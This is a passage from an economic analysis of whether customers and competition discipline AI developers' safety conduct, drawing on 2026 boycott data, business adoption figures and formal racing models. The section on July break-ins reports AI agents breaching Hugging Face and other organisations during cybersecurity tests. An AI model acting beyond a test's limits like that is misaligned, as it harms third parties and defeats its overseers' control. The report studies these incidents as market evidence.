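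Customers could find it hardest to leave a supplier whose AI agents work alongside their staff. Narayanan and Kapur give the example of Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. An agent that works with every team could pick up knowledge that nobody has written down, and the customer would lose that knowledge if it changed suppliers. They compare such an agent to an employee whom the customer cannot fire.

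Doubts about quality can also keep customers with a supplier they trust, even when switching would cost almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that AI help with writing or difficult judgements may be a credence good, because the buyer has no objective standard for assessing it.

Much of this is a forecast, and Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge obstacles. Companies often keep their data in established systems such as Salesforce and SAP, which AI developers don't control. Before signing a contract, large customers can insist on the right to take their data elsewhere, and open standards could make agents easier to replace. OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace for customised chatbots, failed to tie customers to the company. Business use of Claude is growing (Similarweb's count of logins through company accounts has roughly quadrupled since March), but we can't tell from this whether those companies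 could leave.

Narayanan and Kapur's forecast is compatible with Goldstein and Salib's case against natural monopoly, because a rival may be able to build an equally good model even if customers can't easily move their work to it. The market would then resemble the earlier example of fifty accounting software suppliers, each with clinics locked in as customers. Its HHI could fall even as switching suppliers became harder.

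### Where different customers stand

The next table compares three kinds of customer by how many suppliers they can choose from and how hard it is for them to leave.

| Customer | Number of suppliers | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | At least six, although ChatGPT has most of the sessions | Usually low: habits and stored conversations |
| Company that buys through an API | Three or four at the frontier and several close behind | Low: redirecting requests and testing the new model |
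| Company that depends on one supplier's agents and workflows | The same number before it commits, but in practice only one afterwards | High: rebuilding workflows, moving data and retraining staff |

*Own assessment.*

Two companies with the same choice of suppliers can therefore respond differently when their supplier disappoints them. Suppose a rival's model would be worth $200,000 a year more to each company than the one it uses now. The company that buys through an API would spend $50,000 of its engineers' time to switch and recover that in three months. The company with integrated agents would have to spend $3 million. At an interest rate of 10 percent, even a permanent gain of $200,000 a year is worth only $2 million today, so that company stays.

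Narayanan and Kapur recommend that regulators set standards for moving data and connecting rival products before customers become locked in. If such standards cut the second company's cost of leaving from $3 million to $1.5 million, the company would switch, even though it would have no more suppliers to choose from.

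## Have AI customers punished companies for their safety conduct?

Uninstalls of ChatGPT in the United States nearly quadrupled in a day after OpenAI agreed at the end of February 2026 to supply the Pentagon with AI. This is the clearest case of customers punishing an AI developer for its conduct, but they were objecting to surveillance and weapons, not to skipped safety tests. Three events at Anthropic that year were more closely related to safety promises: it weakened its safety policy, restricted its most powerful model in ways some customers disliked, and disclosed break-ins by its models soon after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. The published figures don't isolate a customer response to any of them.

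### The Pentagon contract

The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hours later, OpenAI announced that it would take Anthropic's place, under a contract worth up to $200 million.

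*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) tracks the reaction using data from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. ChatGPT's American uninstalls rose by 295 percent on Saturday, 28 February, and over the four days to 3 March they ran at three times the previous month's average. Claude's American downloads rose by 37 percent on the Friday and another 51 percent on the Saturday, when it took first place in Apple's App Store. On 3 March, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude had become the most popular app on all phones in the country.

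These percentages make the boycott look larger than it was. ChatGPT's daily American users fell 13 percent on the Saturday, but they were only 2 percent below the previous week's level, so part of the drop was probably due to the weekend. Its daily users worldwide rose 3 percent on the Monday. Lee also notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If 1 percent of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown 60 percent.

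In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, the newsletter writer Alberto estimates what a large boycott would have cost OpenAI. He assumes that 10 million people left, which he thinks is more than actually did, and that 5 percent of them had been paying $20 a month. OpenAI would then lose $10 million a month, or $120 million a year, which is about 0.4 percent of the $30 billion it was aiming to earn in 2026.

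He concludes that the boycott barely threatened the company, but the loss should be compared with what OpenAI gained from the contract, not with its total revenue. At $10 million a month, the loss would exceed the entire value of the Pentagon contract after 20 months. So even a small boycott could have made the contract a bad deal for OpenAI, if the boycott lasted that long and the contract led to no further government business.

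### What were the customers objecting to?

OpenAI had not clearly broken a promise. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had agreed with OpenAI on red lines similar to Anthropic's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Some users may not have believed him. Others accused him of opportunism for supporting Anthropic's stand and then signing the deal it had turned down.

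The boycott also began before the contract. Activists launched the QuitGPT campaign in late January, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. They objected to the $12.5 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave to a group supporting Trump, and to the immigration service's use of a screening tool built on OpenAI's technology. One software developer in Singapore was already frustrated with ChatGPT's coding and rambling answers when he read about the donations and cancelled. A cancellation like his is partly a political protest and partly a complaint about quality.

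By mid-February the organisers claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel, but Dagens could not verify that number (*'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT*). After the contract, they claimed 2.5 million signatures. The contract evidently gave the campaign far more publicity, but the publicity reached people who already had other reasons to leave.

The evidence is mixed on whether customers were punishing OpenAI or rewarding Anthropic. Google's Gemini had no part in the dispute and was just as available to people leaving ChatGPT, but its downloads rose only 9 percent while Claude's rose sharply. This suggests that many people came to Claude because of what Anthropic had done, or because they had just heard of Claude. Opinion scores from Pulsar, which tracks online conversation, suggest more punishment than reward. Digiday reports that OpenAI's score fell from 55.5 to 49.3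 out of 100 after the contract, while Anthropic's rose only from 61.2 to 63.9.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and commercial interests may coincide more than its critics had assumed. That is a reasonable reading of the first week, but Anthropic had other advantages. Before the dispute, it ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT, and Quiroz-Gutierrez credits them with lifting Claude from 42nd place in the App Store into the top ten. Some of that effect may have worn off by 22 February, when Lee's figures put Claude more than 20 places below the top. Anthropic had also just released a feature that imports a user's memories from another chatbot, which made switching easier the same week people gained a new reason to switch.

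The protest coincided with a change in OpenAI's conduct. Within days, Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement and said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The timing suggests that public anger mattered, but we can't tell from it how much of the pressure came from lost customers and how much from criticism that would have been just as loud if nobody had deleted the app.

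### What remained by the autumn

According to Apptopia figures in Big Technology, Claude's monthly downloads in the United States rose from about 670,000 in January to 7.42 million in March, then fell 56 percent to 3.26 million in September, still almost five times January's total. Claude's share of daily users was about ten times its January level by the end of the period. An app's audience can grow while its downloads fall, because each month's downloads add to the people who already have the app.

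Claude seems to have gained much of that audience without taking it from ChatGPT. Between January and March, Claude gained 6.75 million monthly downloads and all AI apps together gained 6.46 million, so the other apps' combined downloads fell by only about 290,000. ChatGPT also kept growing. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that by June it had reached a billion monthly app users faster than any app before it. ChatGPT did lose market share, but Hale found that consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini, whose maker had taken no stand on the Pentagon's demands.

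Business customers had begun moving to Anthropic before the boycott. The payments company Ramp publishes a monthly index of the share of its business clients that pay each AI developer. Anthropic's share was growing quickly in October 2025, when it reached 14.3 percent, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*.

In February, Anthropic's adoption rate among businesses in Ramp's data rose by 4.9 percentage points to 24.4 percent, while OpenAI's fell by 1.5 points, the largest monthly fall Ramp had recorded for any AI developer. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* links Anthropic's success partly to the backlash against OpenAI. But OpenAI didn't announce the contract that prompted the backlash until the evening of 27 February, with one day of the month left, so the backlash can't explain the February figures.

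Anthropic's growth also did not obviously speed up afterwards. Its share reached 34.4 percent in April, when The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reported that it had passed OpenAI. That is a gain of about 5 points a month, almost the same as in February. Ramp sometimes revises its figures, so the comparison is rough, but a continuing trend explains the growth at least as well as the boycott does.

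Businesses probably chose Anthropic mainly for Claude Code, its tool for writing software. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian considers OpenAI's Codex roughly as good and cheaper, and wonders whether companies were buying Claude because it had become a mark of identity, like the colour of a text message on an iPhone. If so, Anthropic was earning a premium on its name, of the kind Klein and Leffler described. But the buyers may have found Claude Code better at their own work than the benchmarks implied.

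### The safety policy that changed the same week

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy states which safeguards the company will put in place as its models become more dangerous. A revised version took effect on 24 February, three days before OpenAI announced its contract. The revision dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

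This resembles the safety-test example much more closely than the Pentagon contract does. Anthropic had publicly promised specific steps to limit risk, and keeping that promise could have cost it months of sales. It withdrew the promise, and Claude then had the best week in its history.

Some customers may have left because of the policy, but any losses would be hard to detect because so many new users were joining. Lee's report gives uninstall figures for ChatGPT but not for Claude. At most we can say that the customers who objected were too few to stop Claude's growth.

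Several explanations fit equally well. Most new users had probably never heard of the policy, so *q*, the chance of detection in the earlier formula, would have been low. The information was public, but few people would compare a long policy document with its previous version, whereas the quarrel with the Pentagon was on the front page. Others may have known and not cared, or thought that withdrawing a promise openly was different from breaking it in secret.

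A customer could also have disliked both companies' decisions and still chosen Claude. In Hörner's model, customers judge a firm against its rivals, so Anthropic's reputation for caution could have suffered without the company losing business, provided that OpenAI's suffered more in the same week. If so, the lack of visible punishment reflects how the two companies compared then, and customers might have reacted to the same revision in a quieter month.

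### When the safety measure is the complaint

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, which was then the most powerful model on the market, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Mint reported that some users disliked the guardrails that limited what it would do. Customers also had concerns about data from Fable, which Anthropic retains for safety reasons. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of Anthropic's IPO prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz lists these concerns among the likely reasons the company grew more slowly in the third quarter.

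In this case, the threat of losing customers gave Anthropic a reason to relax its precautions. Drivers in New York who preferred lenient garages put similar pressure on mechanics. A business that wants help with legitimate security research gains nothing from a filter that refuses its requests, and one that handles confidential records may be unable to accept a supplier that keeps copies of them. Most of the people these measures protect are not Anthropic's customers.

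Fable 5 sold less well than its abilities might suggest. Developers charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text. A month after its release, Fable 5 accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's sample bought from Anthropic, while OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25 percent of those they bought from OpenAI.

Ramp attributes this to price. Fable 5 cost roughly $10 per million tokens, twice as much as Sol. As a rough check, Fable 5 made up 6 percent of Anthropic's tokens in the same sample but 11.4 percent of business spending on its models, so a Fable token cost about twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models. Sol made up 25 percent of OpenAI's tokens and 23 percent of the spending, so its buyers paid no premium over OpenAI's other models. Companies content with a cheaper model would have had the same reason to avoid Fable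 5 even if it had no guardrails.

The effect of the guardrails is therefore unknown and may be substantial. A company that finds the model both expensive and restrictive has two reasons to give up on it. To separate them, Anthropic would have to change either the price or the restrictions on the same model and leave the other alone. It did cut the price of a later version, Fable 5.1, in September. The share of business spending on the most advanced models rose from 67.7 to 69.5 percent the following month, but this figure combines Fable with Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's flagships.

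### The break-ins of July

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents took part in the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

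Both companies had failed to keep their models within the limits of a test, a failure close to the core of what a safety promise covers. The next table shows the share of American businesses in Ramp's index that paid each company, starting in June, the last month before the attack on Hugging Face. The figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*.

| Month in 2026 | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | Anthropic's lead (points) |
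|---|---|---|---|
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 3.8 |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | 3.2 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |

*Shares as Ramp first published them. Later revisions make some monthly changes differ slightly from those implied here.*

Neither company's share fell in any month after the break-ins. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that OpenAI gained only 0.09 percentage points in August, the first full month after both disclosures. That small gain is weak evidence of punishment, because OpenAI had done no better in June, when its share fell by 0.1 points.

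In September OpenAI gained 1.12 points and Anthropic gained 0.25, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that Anthropic gained 1.1 points in October while OpenAI stayed flat, which left Anthropic further ahead than before the break-ins. An observer with only the September figures might have concluded that customers had forgiven OpenAI or were punishing Anthropic.

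Spending followed a different pattern from customer numbers. In October, businesses' spending on tokens grew by 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic. OpenAI had also recovered during the summer. A Financial Times report quoted by Simon Willison put its annualised revenue at over $40 billion, up 35 percent in the quarter so far, and linked the jump to the launch of GPT-5.6 in July, the month of the attack on Hugging Face.

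Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards. Besides the concerns about Fable's data, he points to customers' dislike of several Opus models and the quality of OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions claims that businesses use less AI in the summer. None of these explanations depends on customers having reacted to the break-ins.

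### How the price war obscures the answer

Both companies cut their prices repeatedly while customers were learning about the break-ins. Ramp calculates that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 by early autumn. UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September* reports that in September OpenAI halved the price of two GPT-6 models and Anthropic made large cuts to the prices of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

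A company's revenue can therefore fall even if it keeps every customer. After a 41 percent price cut, customers would have to use about 69 percent more tokens to spend as much as before. Token spending in Ramp's data rose 42 percent in July but hardly at all in August and September, although usage kept growing. Kharazian attributes the slowdown mainly to falling prices, along with companies' efforts to save money by setting budgets and sending simple tasks to cheaper models. A reader who knew only about the break-ins might mistake the slowdown for a loss of trust.

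Price cuts could also have hidden a punishment. If OpenAI's reputation had suffered, it might sensibly have charged less, as unlucky firms do in one variant of Hörner's model. The damage would then have reduced its margin rather than its number of customers. But competition from cheaper models would have pushed prices down anyway, and Anthropic was also cutting its prices.

### What can be inferred without a comparison group?

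To measure the effect of the break-ins, we would need to know how many customers each company would have had without them. An economist would normally estimate this from a similar company that had no incident, but the two leading suppliers had incidents within weeks of each other.

Market shares can show at most that customers punished one company more than the other, because losses on both sides can cancel out. Suppose that 3 percent of each company's business customers had switched to the other over safety conduct. Anthropic would have lost about 1.3 percentage points to OpenAI and gained about 1.2 from it. Their shares would have changed by only about 0.1 points, less than Ramp's usual revisions.

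Ramp's index would also miss customers who moved only part of their work. In September, 43.8 percent of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, but only 55.9 percent paid for any AI. So at least 28.5 percent of businesses, or half of those that bought AI, paid both. A business that paid both could move most of its requests from one supplier to the other and still count as a customer of each.

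xAI, the maker of Grok, may seem a suitable comparison. Its share of Ramp's businesses rose from 4 percent in July to 6.3 percent in October, after it had become part of SpaceXAI. But a rival makes a poor comparison group in a test of this kind, because it gains whatever customers the others lose, which would make the punishment look larger than it was. xAI also had a popular new agent, which Ramp considers the reason for its growth.

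The share of businesses paying for AI kept rising, by 0.4 percentage points in August, about 0.6 in September and 1 in October. The break-ins may have discouraged some businesses from starting to pay for AI, but they didn't cause a general loss of customers across the industry.

The evidence rules out a large, lasting net loss of business customers after the break-ins, but it doesn't settle whether there were smaller effects. Contracts probably don't explain why so few customers left. Companies tell Kharazian that their agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are not very restrictive, and Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching between their models minimal. Switching may be harder for companies whose workflows depend on one supplier's agents. The others more likely stayed because they cared more about price and performance than about safety, or because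 they saw no safer supplier.

Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers. Most of these businesses are technology, finance and technical services firms backed by venture capital, and their engineering departments do most of the spending. They are better able than ordinary consumers to understand a report about escaped agents. If they decided together that a supplier had become dangerous and left, its revenue could fall sharply while its number of customers barely changed.

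NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results. The warning is part of more than 90 pages of risk factors. Companies write these partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show how large a loss Anthropic expects. The reputational incentive depends on that expectation, and Anthropic could expect a large loss even if no customer had ever left over safety.

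Purchase records from individual businesses would provide a better test. Researchers could check whether companies that kept private models or data on Hugging Face moved more of their work away from OpenAI after July than similar companies that kept none there. Both groups would have faced the same prices and new models, so prices and models could not easily explain a difference between them.

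## Do the reputation models apply to AI safety promises?

The reputation models apply fairly well to promises about an AI product's everyday performance but poorly to promises to prevent rare disasters. They assume that customers find out whether a firm kept its promise, care whether it did, and buy often, and that the firm expects a long future. A chatbot's customers buy often, and they notice and care when it keeps giving wrong answers. But a developer can skip a test for dangerous capabilities without any customer noticing, and most of the people it endangers may never have bought anything from it.

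### What customers learn from using a model

A company that uses AI to write software finds out within hours whether the code runs. It may send the developer thousands of requests a day, and it can put the same request to a rival's model for comparison. Everyday reliability is therefore close to an experience good. Such frequent purchases also reduce the price premium needed to keep the developer honest. If customers notice poor quality within a day and the interest rate is 10 percent a year, a premium of only a tenth of a cent a unit is enough to offset the $4 a unit the developer could save by lowering quality.

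Customers learn almost nothing about a developer's precautions against disasters from repeated use. Suppose a precaution cuts the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and customers think there is a 50% chance that the developer takes it. Ten releases without a catastrophe would raise that probability by only a quarter of a percentage point. Even a catastrophe would lower it only to one in three.

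The precaution is therefore a credence good. Customers can learn about it only from someone with access to the company, such as an auditor, a regulator or an employee who speaks out. Adding rival developers does not give customers that access.

The next table compares three kinds of promise.

| Promise | Can customers detect a breach? | Who suffers from a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| The model will work reliably | Usually, and quickly | Mostly customers |
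| The developer will not train on a customer's data | Hardly ever | Customers |
| The developer will take precautions against catastrophes | Hardly ever before a catastrophe | Mostly people who are not customers |

*Own assessment.*

### Promises not to learn from customers' data

Anthropic promises not to train its models on what business customers submit, and OpenAI promises the same unless the customer agrees. In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, published by the legal site Lawfare, Dinneen and Vagle (2026) argue that these promises may weaken as the developers gain market power. A law firm's requests can reveal its strategies, and a software company's can reveal its code. A developer that learned from these requests could start selling competing services. Dinneen and Vagle accept that outsiders don't know whether any developer is doing this.

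A developer could break the promise in secret. Only the developer knows exactly what went into its training data, so customers would need a whistleblower or a disclosure rule to find out. The developer could also exploit the wording. Anthropic's terms rule out training models on customers' content, but they do not define training, and Dinneen and Vagle doubt that the terms clearly cover uses such as building tests for new models. For now, a developer would have to store the data until its next training run, but if future models learn continually from their users, it will not need to, and a breach will be even harder to detect.

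Alternatively, a developer could change its terms openly. AI suppliers usually reserve the right to amend their agreements, and a customer that depends on a model with no equivalent may have to accept the changes. For example, Anthropic does not offer Fable 5 to organisations that require it to retain none of their data. Anthropic says it needs the data for safety work and does not train on it, so this is not a broken promise. But it suggests that a developer with an outstanding model can obtain terms that customers would otherwise refuse.

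In the promise-keeping condition, secrecy lowers *q*, the chance of detection, and customers' dependence raises *B*, the profit of a distrusted firm. The developer in the starting example keeps its word only if customers have at least a one-in-three chance of discovering a breach. The saving from breaking a promise may also grow with market power, because customers' data are worth more to a developer that can enter their markets.

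Market power matters most when the developer changes its terms openly. A developer with many rivals could cheat in secret just as easily, and if competition had reduced its margin, it would lose less if caught. Dinneen and Vagle also recognise that developers may be unable to coerce customers if several developers compete at the frontier or if open-weight models come close to the best. They think American antitrust law offers little help to customers who lack alternatives, because it forbids a dominant firm from excluding its rivals but generally lets the firm impose harsh terms on its customers.

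### When other people bear the risk

Customers who could observe every precaution might still refuse to pay for one that mainly protects other people. Suppose the precaution in the earlier example costs $40 million per release and the catastrophe would cause $50 billion of harm. Cutting the risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 prevents $50 million of expected harm, so the precaution is worth its cost. But if customers would suffer only 2 percent of the harm, the precaution is worth only $1 million to them. A developer that charged them for it would lose business to one that skipped it, even if everyone knew what both had done.

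Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces add to the pressure of legal liability when a product harms its buyers, but provide too little discipline against catastrophes that harm others. Liability may not fill the gap either. If the developer in the example is worth $10 billion, it can pay for at most a fifth of the harm, which makes it what lawyers call judgment-proof. The precaution then saves it at most $10 million in expected damages, less than the $40 million cost.

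Trout works for an AI insurance company and proposes compulsory insurance as part of the solution, so he has an interest in finding that markets fall short. But the argument does not depend on his remedy. New York's drivers had plenty of garages to choose from and little reason to pay for cleaner air for everyone else.

Some customers do care about strangers, as the people who deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract showed. They might value a precaution even if they were in no danger themselves. But their concern would have to be strong. In the example, they would cover the cost only if they valued other people's safety almost four-fifths as much as those people do.

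A catastrophe could also damage the reputation of every AI developer. Trout compares such a catastrophe to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In the models of collective reputation described earlier, a firm in a concentrated industry bears more of the damage it causes, so having few developers could encourage care in this way.

### A large prize and a shared disaster

A developer may expect being first to matter more than anything its customers could do to it later. Let *W* be the value of winning a race to build the most powerful AI, and let *w* be the amount by which breaking a promise raises the developer's chance of winning. The promise-keeping condition becomes:

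s + wW ≤ q × [δ/(1 − δ)] × (G − B)

Suppose the prize is worth $3 billion, and skipping the safety test brings the release forward enough to raise the developer's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. Skipping the test then gives the developer an expected gain of $150 million, on top of what it saves by not testing.

A developer also gives future profit less weight if a disaster might end its business whether or not it keeps its promise, for example because a rival's model causes the disaster. If *d* is the chance of such a disaster in each period, the developer weights next period's profit by (1 − d)δ instead of δ. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a 30 percent chance of disaster, that weight falls to 0.56. Losing a dollar of profit in every future period then costs the developer the equivalent of $1.27 today instead of $4.

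The next table applies each change separately to the three markets in the first section, assuming that customers detect every breach. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Market | Saving | Future loss | Saving plus prize | Future loss with disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 120 | 190 | 38 |
| Competition hits the distrusted firm hardest | 30 | 160 | 180 | 51 |
| Competition hits the trusted firm hardest | 30 | 20 | 180 | 6 |

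With the prize, the developer breaks its promise in all three markets. The risk of disaster cuts the future loss by 68 percent in each market, and the developer then keeps its promise only where a distrusted firm loses the most to competition. Market structure still affects the loss, but a large enough prize or risk outweighs that effect.

The prize has this effect only if the developer would keep it after customers learned of the breach. If nobody would buy the winning model from a distrusted company, the prize is part of *G* and gives the developer another reason to be honest. The effect therefore depends largely on whether customers could do without a model far better than any other.

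The developer has a different reason for care if it might cause a disaster that ruins it. In the starting case, its future profit is worth $400 million. If skipping the test raised the chance of ruin by 10 percentage points, the expected loss would be $40 million, as much as the developer saves. This calculation includes profit from customers who could not have left, so a dominant firm does have more to lose from its own destruction. However, the developer ignores any harm beyond the loss of its own business. And if customers can discover the breach only through a disaster that closes the company, they cannot punish the company for it.

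### Competition among companies that use AI

For everyday accidents, competition can make companies invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profits. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots answer questions about bookings. An agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice loses reputation or pays a penalty. Tsoy assumes that the provider suffers neither directly.

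The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each company then negotiates a fee for using it, decides how much safety training to add, and chooses how much to sell. Its cost per unit is:

c = a + b/(k + nᵝ′)ᵝ

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures the cost of accidents, *k* is the company's own safety data and *n* is the provider's. The exponent β measures how quickly more data reduce accidents. The exponent β′, between 0 and 1, allows for the provider's data being less suited to the company's work.

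Tsoy's Proposition 5.1 is that each company adds training until the total reaches a target:

k + nᵝ′ = (βbA/ℓ)^(1/(1 + β))

In this formula, ℓ is the cost of a unit of the company's safety data and *A* measures how much its profit rises when its costs fall. The company adds nothing if the provider has already gone beyond the target. If the provider does more, companies do less, but the total never falls.

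A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The company gains from those sales, although the industry as a whole does not. Competing companies therefore set a higher target than the one that would maximise industry profit (Proposition 5.3). The next table shows how both targets change with the number of companies, on an index where 100 is the target that two competing companies choose.

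| Companies | Safety level they choose | Level that maximises industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 |
| 5 | 80 | 42 |
| 10 | 62 | 24 |

*Own calculation from Tsoy's formulas, for close substitutes (γ = 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, while companies add to the provider's training.*

The finding that competition raises safety above the industry's profit-maximising level does not mean that more competitors make products safer. An industry of ten companies exceeds its profit-maximising level by much more than an industry of two, yet its products are less safe because each company sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents. With enough companies, the provider's training can replace their own. Safety then rises with the number of companies because the provider can sell the improvement to all of them.

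In this example, when the market has three or more companies, they also invest more than would maximise market welfare, which Tsoy defines as consumers' gains from buying plus industry profit. This measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so the result doesn't show that the companies are too careful.

The provider may invest too little in safety because it collects only part of the benefit through its fees. For example, if it charges a subscription and has half of the bargaining power, and β′ is 0.5, it supplies a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit, as long as companies still add their own training. It would supply more if it had more bargaining power, so market power upstream can improve safety here, even though the provider has no reputation at stake.

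The main model has only one provider, so it can't show how rivalry between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google affects their investment. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers lower-impact errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more safety training. His results therefore apply to the reliability of AI products, not to precautions against disasters.

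### When caution lets a rival in

An established developer that protects its reputation may lose ground to a newcomer with less to protect. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an incumbent and an entrant that each train a model for both performance and safety. Each suffers reputational damage if its model falls below a minimum level of safety, which is higher for the incumbent.

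Jagadeesan and colleagues assume this difference. They justify it partly by regulation, which often places heavier duties on companies that train models with a lot of computing power. They also expect the public to find more violations at a large company because more people use its model, much as Klerman argued about defective products.

Each developer labels some of its training examples with the answer that is best for performance and the rest with the answer that is safest. Because the two answers differ, meeting a strict safety limit reduces performance, and beyond some point more data cannot make up for the loss. An entrant with a looser limit and finite data can therefore outperform an incumbent with infinite data.

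An entrant with no safety limit needs about as much data as the incumbent when the incumbent has little. Over a fairly narrow middle range, a 16-fold increase in the incumbent's data raises the amount the entrant needs only about 8-fold, based on an estimate of how language models improve with data. Beyond that range, further data for the incumbent barely raise the requirement. An entrant with a safety limit needs more data the closer its limit is to the incumbent's.

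Jagadeesan and colleagues present this as good news for competition because it lowers barriers to entry, but it is less reassuring for safety. If customers choose the model that performs best, the pressure that makes a large developer careful can drive its customers to a smaller developer under less pressure. The result suggests that any extra care by dominant developers may be hard to sustain against rivals under less scrutiny, though it does not establish that dominant developers are more careful.

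### How rivalry speeds up development

Developers may also neglect safety to stay ahead of one another, whatever their customers think. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an early model of this problem, published by Armstrong and colleagues in 2016. In the model, each developer decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner of the race benefits only if no disaster follows. A developer that gives up safety improves its chance of winning, which encourages its rivals to do the same.

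*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

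For example, suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it, but carries a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost every firm $500 billion. Building it has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −$20 billion, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if two rivals are going to build it anyway, a third firm expects to lose $100 billion by staying out. If it joins and the risk stays the same, it has a one-in-three chance of winning the $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, so it expects to lose about $73 billion. A catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it raced, as Dziuda explains in an interview with the University of Chicago Harris School (2026).

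Two profit-seeking firms can sometimes restrain themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm chooses any speed from a complete pause to a full race, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more capable AI model doesn't get ahead of safety knowledge. If it does, a disaster may end both firms' profits at any time, and the risk generally grows with the gap.

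Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year if both race, safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, and the risk is constant once a model is past the limit. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, both firms earn more by keeping pace with safety knowledge than by racing if racing carries a disaster rate above 10 percent a year. But at intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so each firm may race because it expects the other to, even though both would earn more from restraint. The racing equilibrium disappears only at high levels of risk.

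Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their models can do until release, because one firm can then build a long lead before the other responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) uses a related model and finds that when the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rivals stop. If firms can't observe one another well, each may keep developing in the hope that the others will stop. Secrecy therefore weakens restraint between developers as well as customers' ability to discipline them.

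*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how the number of AI developers might affect how fast they advance. In the model, each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it delays the developer's profits and may let a rival win a commercial prize. A catastrophe caused by any one developer wipes out the value of all of them.

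A developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard, a measure of accumulated danger, by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

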